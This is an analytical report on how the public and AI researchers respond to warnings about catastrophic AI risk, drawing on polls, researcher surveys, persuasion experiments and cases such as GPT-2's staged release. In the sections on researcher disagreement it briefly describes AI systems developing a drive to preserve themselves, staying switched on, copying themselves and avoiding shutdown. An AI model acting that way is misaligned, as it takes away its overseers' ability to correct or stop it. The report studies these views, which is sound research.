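The answer weakens the charge of hypocrisy but doesn't remove it, because an insincere company could give the same reason for building what it says it fears. Slowing down before competitors had agreed to do the same would be stronger evidence that a company is sincere.

### What the public believed

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

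The two groups must overlap. Even if they overlapped as little as possible, the share of Americans who were both worried about survival and distrustful of the companies' leaders would be:

73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

So at least about half the country shared the companies' concern and also distrusted the people who ran them. People may have picked up the worry elsewhere. A truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about AI that autumn brought up the film *The Terminator*. People may also be worried partly because they distrust the leaders, since a dangerous technology is more alarming when those controlling it seem reckless or greedy. And someone who doesn't trust a company to protect them might still believe it when it admits something that seems to be against its interests.

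Suspicion that the warnings are a trick is less common than distrust in general. Landymore reports that in a poll of more than 2,000 adults, published by *Politico* on 16 September, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. The other 74% didn't choose that answer, though some may have been unsure, so Jones's worry that the public no longer knows what to believe seems premature. Even so, a quarter of the public is a lot of people for a speaker to lose from the outset.

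Before the September warnings, CBS News (2026) had asked about the companies' motives more broadly. In its poll of 13–15 May, people said yes or no to four things that AI companies might be trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI:

- giving themselves more power (78% yes)
- replacing human workers with AI (78%)
- making scientific and medical advances (71%)
- making tasks easier for people (68%)

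By the same arithmetic, at least 49% thought the companies wanted both power and scientific progress, so many people evidently see their motives as mixed. The question was about why companies promote AI, so the answers don't show what people think of their motives for issuing warnings.

### How much the wording matters

Polls in 2026 differed widely on how many Americans fear extinction from AI. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI would likely cause human extinction. *Politico*'s figure was 63%, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), and Quinnipiac's was 73%. Most of the difference probably comes from the statements people were asked to agree with.

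| Poll | Dates | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico* | September 2026 | There is at least a "moderate risk" | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be concerned about it and might call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. The 63% in the *Politico* poll includes 20% who saw a "significant risk", 17% who thought extinction "almost certain", and 26% who said "moderate", which is a vague term. The dates also differ, so opinion may have changed between the first poll and the other two, but these figures don't show how much.

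The number of options in a poll also affects the answers. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. Quinnipiac offered four options about the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a poll published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

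Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about harm in different ways. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. That answer was chosen by 52%, while 39% said AI does more harm. Quinnipiac's March and September polls reported only more harm, more good or no opinion, and in both polls more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

People can also believe in the danger without making it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues, while roughly 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. Overall, 6% of voters named AI. Those who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to name it (about 7%, or 2 out of 27) than everyone else (about 5%, or 4 out of 73).

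The "Don't care" in the poll's headline is too strong. Voters who can name only two issues have to leave out many others, and some may think that politicians can't do anything about AI. The truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* said he had no way to control where the technology was going. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks opinion could shift quickly once a theoretical danger starts to affect people's lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls didn't show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

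### Did the warnings change opinion?

The best comparison is a question Quinnipiac asked in the same form before and after September: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? In April 2025, 44% said it would do more harm. The figure was 55% in Quinnipiac University's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% in the September poll.

The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is:

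√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The measured change was −2 points, but the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. Answers to this question changed a lot in the year before the warnings and hardly at all afterwards. But people may not think of extinction when a pollster asks about their daily lives, so the warnings could have raised fear of a catastrophe without affecting the answers.

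Quinnipiac also found that in March, 80% of respondents were concerned about AI, and in September, 73% were concerned about its threat to human survival. These figures don't show that concern fell, because the March question covered everything from jobs to privacy.

Survey answers about the speed of AI development point the same way as those about daily life. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about a poll released on 8 October by the AP and the research centre NORC, reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. The Washington Stand quotes a June survey by the Pew Research Center in which between 61% and 65% of every age group said that AI was advancing too quickly. Because different organizations asked the two questions, the comparison could miss a small change in opinion, but a large one is unlikely.

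Other surveys found discontent with AI before September. Gallup's share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

There is less evidence about fear of extinction itself. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was 36% in YouGov's survey of late November and early December 2024. YouGov found that it rose again during 2025, well before Coxon resigned. If a poll found more concern in late September than in, for example, May, researchers would have to separate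 the effect of the warnings from a rise that was already under way.

That caution applies to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll taken on 18–21 September, ten days after the resignation. An effect should show up at about that point, but a quick rise in concern would also fit the earlier trend.

The effect of the warnings is even harder to isolate because the midterm elections were approaching and candidates were arguing about data centers. Nobody randomly assigned some Americans to hear about Coxon and others not to, so the polls have no control group. Landymore concludes from the *Politico* poll that the public is, by and large, "buying what AI leaders are saying". A safer conclusion is that most of the public agreed with the leaders about the danger, because the poll doesn't show how many people already agreed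 before the leaders spoke or how many the leaders persuaded.

Agreement also depended on politics, more for some questions than others. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. They differed slightly more on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the AP and NORC that AI was developing too fast. The September YouGov poll found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

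The division seems to be fairly new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. The Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show whether the warnings, the change of president or something else changed liberals' minds. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may now make it harder for company leaders to persuade his supporters, whatever their message or tone.

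The polls are even less useful for judging tone, because Coxon's accusation, Hubinger's number and Amodei's proposal reached the public within days of each other. If the warnings did change opinion, a before-and-after comparison would show only their combined effect.

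## What persuades sceptical AI researchers and engineers?

AI researchers and engineers can check some of the evidence about AI for themselves, which most of the public can't. They are also the most likely to be accused in a moralizing warning. There have been many surveys of them, but few studies have tested what changes their minds.

### How sceptical are AI researchers?

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of a survey, begun in 2016, of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or do similar lasting damage by taking away people's power over their future, and that 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round,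 in which between 38% and 51% gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

Researchers' answers to the extinction question vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%.

Researchers have become more interested in safety over time. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 47% wanted the field to give safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68%, but its sample was different and it defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust, which few engineers would oppose. Respondents in 2016 also assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI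 would set off very rapid progress. Half gave the argument a 40% chance or less of being broadly correct.

A University College London survey seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in June and July 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Nine per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in another survey.

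Both sets of results can be right. Someone may think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals using AI this year. The full list of answers in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk (3.4%) gives:

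3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.0% = 10.4%

That figure is an upper limit on how many had this kind of worry, because the team sometimes put one answer in several categories. Counted the same way, at most 10.5% worried most about hype or about the public misunderstanding AI. One of them complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". For researchers with this worry, a dramatic warning adds to the hype or misunderstanding.

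O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts' questions are badly framed because they treat researchers as experts on the future and hide the researchers' uncertainty. They also point out that the organization focuses on existential risk. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and answers what she regards as misunderstandings. The results of both surveys depend on who chose to reply. University College London emailed 99,516 people and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4%.

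Newer evidence suggests that researchers have become more worried. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so if the two samples are similar, opinion has shifted by more than the difference between the two percentages.

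*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through recommendations and their own contacts, so the group probably leaned towards people already interested in the subject.

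*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' caution to the field's history. The field twice lost its reputation by promising too much, in periods known as AI winters, and its members learned to value rigorous results over predictions. The author thinks this history matters less now, because so many capabilities already exist that little speculation is needed. Some of the author's colleagues readily agree that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet "seem to live their lives as before". So persuading researchers that powerful AI is coming may change little about what they do.

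### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most detailed study of what divides researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from the most common objections AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates.

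The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average ratings for three of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
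|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both (43% + 77% − 100%). These people object to how others talk about the danger, or to how large others think it is, but they don't dismiss it.

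Field also asked participants how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the theory that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Just 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated (r = −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

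The correlation is weak evidence that explaining the theory converts sceptics. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample know the vocabulary and worry about AI as part of their job, and they alone may account for much of the correlation.

### What happened when experts read the arguments

Field then tested the idea more directly. Survey software assigned each participant at random to one of four short readings, and participants rated the nine statements again afterwards:

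- **Stuart Russell**, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why a capable system with the wrong objective is dangerous
- **Bill Joy's** "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that concentrates on other technologies
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner's** "Situational Awareness", a vivid and emotional account of the near future
- **a *Wired* news story** about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI and served as the comparison

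Participants found Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing. Russell argues from a problem engineers often see, in which a system that optimizes for some variables and ignores the rest tends to push the ignored ones to extremes. Suppose a company builds software to schedule delivery vans and rewards it only for the number of parcels delivered. If an extra hour of driving delivers even one more parcel, the software will cut the drivers' rest to nothing. It does this without malice, because the programmer left rest out of its objective, and a more capable system would do the same thing more thoroughly.

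After reading, participants were slightly more concerned, but the shift was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and no reading was clearly more persuasive than another. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive about them.

It may also just be that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached the final part, which leaves about 22 per reading. With two groups of that size, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

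d = 2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84

By convention that is a large effect. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but a typical difference between two messages is nearer 0.2, and detecting that would take about 390 people per reading. So the study shows that a short article doesn't transform experts' opinions, but it can't show that articles have no effect or that a calm article does as well as a dramatic one.

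The readings differed in author, age, length and argument as well as tone. Russell's may have done best because it was calmer, but his reputation and technical reasoning could also explain the result.

### Interviews and preferred readings

Gates had already tried longer conversations in 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and presenting the standard arguments for worry. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interviewer can answer a researcher's own objections, which an article can't do. But there was no comparison group, and people may overstate how much a conversation changed them. A lasting effect on beliefs also doesn't necessarily mean more concern.

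*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a small pilot that Gates ran with Collin Burns. They showed introductory materials to randomly chosen authors from three big machine learning conferences, who rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. Participants liked Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" best. A talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to fellow language researchers came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Participants tended not to like an article by Ajeya Cotra, and liked a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith least.

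Field describes the pattern as a preference for technical texts that machine learning researchers write for one another. Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI risk. Engineers start from the problems of existing systems and ask which will get worse, while philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and readily use thought experiments. Steinhardt's essay leads readers from the engineers' approach towards the philosophers'. Carlsmith's report is long and works through a chain of premises about systems that didn't exist when he wrote it.

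None of the disliked texts is especially preachy, so the pilot is better evidence about style of argument than about moral tone. Like Field's ratings, it also measured whether people liked a text, which doesn't show whether the text changed their views. Russell's piece ranked first in Field's study but only in the middle in the pilot, partly because it had stronger competition there.

### Months of argument

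In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts debated the same questions for several months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. The debate hardly brought the two groups' views on AI closer together. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

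The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the source of their disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
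| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each side changed its estimate by about a fifth, and the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, not engineers, so the result may not apply to people who build AI.

The two groups understood each other's arguments, and both saw a substantial chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within a thousand years. They disagreed mainly about this century. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The groups also looked for events by 2030 that would bring their views closer together, such as an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Even the most useful of these would have only slightly reduced their disagreement.

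In 2025, the institute reviewed the tournament forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But people who had forecast near-term progress more accurately were no more or less worried about extinction. A sceptic who was wrong about capabilities therefore has good reason to reconsider how fast AI is moving, but that error doesn't settle how dangerous the result will be.

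### GPT-2: a warning nobody outside could check

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, and held back the rest because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and spam. It called the decision an experiment. OpenAI blamed nobody and made modest claims in the announcement, but newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

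Many AI researchers complained that nobody outside the company could test the claim, that secrecy would hold back academic research, and that the company was using an unproven danger to attract publicity. The restrained wording did not prevent these complaints, which were about evidence and motive.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, which suggests that withholding the full model had done little to protect the public. By November, two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own full-size copy.

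Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one sceptic who did change his mind. He had built a copy of GPT-2 too and planned to publish it in protest, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He came to think that researchers should get used to holding things back before somebody built something dangerous, though he did not conclude that GPT-2 itself was. These conversations changed his decision by giving him a different argument from the one in the original warning, which fits Gates's experience with interviews.

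### NeurIPS: making researchers write the warnings

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible harm to society. Authors could write that the requirement didn't apply to their work. Some researchers welcomed the requirement, while others said they had no expertise in predicting social effects, or that a theorem has no foreseeable consequences.

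Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). Paper authors differed greatly in how much they engaged, and many discussed benefits more readily than harms. In 2021 the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

Reactance theory predicts some resentment of a compulsory moral exercise. There was some, but nobody measured how much of it came from the compulsion and how much from the extra work. A researcher can also write a paragraph about misuse to get a paper accepted without believing it. The statements are therefore evidence of compliance, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone became more worried.

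### Cryptography: a warning that someone else confirmed

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

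As with GPT-2, a company used restrained language that blamed nobody to ask technical people to accept a danger without seeing the evidence. This time, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported outside confirmation from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed. The agency called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. The companies also acted on their own warning by planning to switch to the newer standards earlier, in the first half of 2027.

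Outside confirmation is worth more when the outsider could have said no. Suppose a security engineer starts with even odds that the companies have found a real weakness. If the agency would confirm 90% of real discoveries and only 5% of mistaken ones, the odds become:

1 × (0.90 / 0.05) = 18

That is a 95% chance that the weakness is real. If the agency had mostly repeated what the Americans told it, and would have confirmed 60% of mistaken discoveries, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance. The figures are invented, but they show why engineers would want to know how much of the mathematics the agency checked itself. The announcement is too recent for anyone to have surveyed cryptographers about whether they believed it.

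This kind of confirmation has limits for warnings about AI. A weakness in a cipher already exists, so another expert who sees the method can verify it. OpenAI's worry about GPT-2, by contrast, was a forecast of what other people would do. Warnings of catastrophe contain both kinds of claim. An independent body can check whether a model escaped its test environment, but no agency can confirm a 10% chance of extinction in the same way.

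### Do they object to the tone or to the evidence?

Field asked participants what they found implausible or problematic about their reading, and published four of the answers. Two criticized extending a trend line into the future. One complained about restrictions on AI development. The fourth read, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." None of the four complained of being blamed or lectured, though Field selected the answers and none of the readings was chosen because it blamed anyone.

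The fourth answer mixes the two kinds of objection, which may be hard to separate for engineers. People in AI remember the field's broken promises, so dramatic writing can look like a sign that the writer has no results to show. An engineer who dislikes the drama might therefore be guessing that the evidence is weak, and a calmer version of the same article would remove that clue without adding evidence. Two of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, both academics, disliked the term "intelligence explosion".

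Some technical people have signed a carefully worded warning about AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It attributes the problem to competitive pressure and accuses no one. It asks only that the US government support work on tools for pacing development, and does not ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". Many employees would presumably have refused to sign a text that called them reckless. But the signatories may already have held these views, and the vague request probably attracted signatures too, so we can't tell from the statement whether its tone persuaded anyone.

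No experiment has compared how AI researchers respond to the same warning with and without moral judgement. Almost all claims about how engineers react to a moralizing tone are therefore inferred from studies of other people, as the table shows.

| Claim about AI researchers | Direct evidence | Evidence from other people |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer technical arguments from their own field | Gates's pilot and, weakly, Field's readings; both measured liking | Messages that match people's motives persuade better |
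| Dramatic writing puts them off | A few written comments | Frightening health messages usually persuade slightly better |
| Commands make them resist | None | A small loss of persuasion |
| Blame makes them doubt the danger | None | People dislike those they expect to judge them; effects on belief are largely untested |
| They discount a speaker who ignores his own advice | None | A large loss of credibility in climate surveys |

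Inferring engineers' reactions from experiments on the public could be wrong in either direction. Engineers can read the technical case and often have firm opinions about it, so a speaker's manner may affect them less than it affects people who have nothing else to go on. But it may also affect them more, because they have more at stake. Participants in most of the public experiments read about someone else's conduct or a small change to their own habits. An engineer who hears that her work is a gamble with other people's lives has a career, friends and a self-image to defend, and no study of vaccine tweets or garden tiles put its participants in that position.

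## Should a warning be blunt or reserved?

Some people who fear AI think most warnings about it are too timid, and others think they are too harsh. Both complaints cover several choices, including how large a danger to describe, how certain to sound, whether to mention objections, and what to say about the people responsible. A speaker can be blunt in one and reserved in another, and the evidence is different for each.

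### The case for bluntness

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners are very good at picking up social cues. He says they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

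He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that AI might one day help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI systems could wipe people out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares draws the same lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares blamed the bill's mildness, because people who expect everyone to die don't normally ask for annual reports. "People can often tell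 when you're being fishy," he writes. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

His best evidence is the reaction to his blunt book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how blunt warnings affect the people who have the most to lose by agreeing.

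In a note, Soares explains that by "cowardice" he means timid content, not a gentle tone, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. He gave examples while discussing the essay with readers on the forum LessWrong, where it was titled *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. A courageous speaker might say, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," and a timid one that "in some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk". One reader noticed that his courageous examples all stated the speaker's own view, which left the listener free to disagree, while the timid ones assumed agreement ("we can all agree that…"). If reactance theory is right, the courageous examples should annoy people less, although they describe a much greater danger.

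Other readers thought confidence could mislead. Soares answered that people who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% forget how much they agree on. An engineer who can't tell whether a bridge has a 25% or a 90% chance of collapsing will close it either way, and has no reason to sound hesitant. But a reader who takes the 25% view replied that how AI development stops matters, and that a badly planned stop could make things worse. On that view, a speaker can be sure that the danger is unacceptable and still be unsure what to recommend.

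### The case for reserve

Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik make a careful case for reserve, but their argument is about blame. Their main historical example is tuberculosis, which doctors thought was hereditary before 1880. After doctors learned that it was infectious, campaigners began a crusade that treated hygiene as a virtue. They blamed women for bad housekeeping, and poor people for catching a disease that their living conditions made much harder to avoid. The stigma still hinders prevention and treatment in some low-income countries.

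Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik argue that people wrongly condemn others partly because they don't yet know the relevant facts, rely on irrelevant ones, or misunderstand what causes what. They argue that this happened again with COVID-19, when people blamed others for catching a virus that nearly everyone would catch eventually. They advise against condemning anyone at least until the situation is better understood, but allow that condemnation is sometimes right, for example when someone infects others on purpose.

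Their own paper shows how easy it is to claim more than the evidence supports. They argue that the unvaccinated were not harming others because COVID-19 vaccines prevent neither infection nor transmission, yet they also accept that vaccination may make people somewhat less likely to infect others. A lower chance of infecting others matters morally, even if it doesn't justify the abuse that unvaccinated people received.

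Their argument applies well to AI. A researcher who says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe when the true figure is 0.1% has made a mistake, but if he has also said that everyone building AI is gambling with other people's lives, he has wronged thousands of people. So blame needs stronger evidence than a warning does. Kraaijeveld is stricter about governments, which he thinks should never condemn individuals or their behaviour to promote health. He finds moral messages conditionally acceptable only when they praise a collective goal, such as a healthy society.

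Speakers can avoid moralizing without playing down a danger. The tuberculosis campaigners could have told people exactly how the disease spread and how many it killed without blaming women and the poor. A speaker can follow both Soares, who wants speakers to describe the danger in full, and Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, who want them to be slower to condemn.

Some of Soares's readers do object to holding back blame. One wanted campaigners to stigmatize people who work on advanced AI, as earlier movements had stigmatized slavery and landmines. Another replied that everyone agrees it is bad to hurt children, but people are split on whether AI threatens humanity, so shaming wouldn't change minds. The campaign against slavery doesn't settle whether shaming works, because it also used arguments, laws and boycotts, and we can't know how it would have gone without the shaming.

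### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A speaker who gives a range or admits doubt might seem honest or uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed in Britain. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

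The table combines all four experiments and shows how much each addition changed trust compared with giving the number alone, as an effect size (d).

| What the text added | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range reduced trust almost not at all. The vague statement reduced it a good deal more, mostly trust in the number. About 65% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the plain figure would trust it more than someone who read the vague statement. Compared with someone who saw the range, that person would trust it more about 54% of the time.

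The same team then tested ways of stating uncertainty on the BBC News website. Readers of a story on 15 October 2019 saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the wording made no detectable difference to trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians.

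Warnings are about the future, and people might judge forecasts differently from current figures. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first repeated the comparison with COVID-19 hospital statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Then they gave 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week (591, with a range from 371 to 1,081). People found the forecast more uncertain than the current figure but no less trustworthy, and adding the range to either did not measurably reduce trust.

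Similarly, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies found no effect.

This is good news for people who warn about AI, with some reservations. Government statisticians and epidemiologists calculate their ranges from data. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at "10%, but it could be 1% or 50%" is reporting a judgement with a far wider range. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the range made little difference, but even their doubled range was narrow by comparison. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites research in which people relied more on others' estimates of things like calories when the range was narrow.

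AI researchers also disagree with one another, and reporting disagreement is worse for credibility than admitting a gap in knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that admitting a gap slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a slightly negative effect (d = −0.12). A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes an experiment that used the question of whether aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. People found sources less credible when half the experts said yes and half said no than when the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

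AI researchers disagree about the size of catastrophic risks, and a speaker can't honestly claim otherwise. But most participants in Field's survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, even though many thought the risks were overstated. A speaker could begin with that agreement and then explain the disagreement about size.

### Hedging words and sceptical listeners

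Gretton and Mastroianni also describe an experiment that comes close to Soares's point about apologetic wording. Professional hedges such as "may" did not give people a worse impression of a speaker. Colloquial ones such as "sort of" did, but only among people who scored lower on scientific reasoning. So people may think less of a speaker for sounding embarrassed but not for sounding careful, though "sort of" could also have seemed uneducated rather than embarrassed.

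Sceptics may respond differently from people who already agree when a speaker admits uncertainty. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people lose more trust when the uncertain evidence supports what they already think. If so, admitting uncertainty about AI's risks could reduce trust among people who already fear AI but have little effect on those who don't. However, Van der Bles and colleagues found that people who liked immigration and people who disliked it reacted alike to uncertainty about migration statistics.

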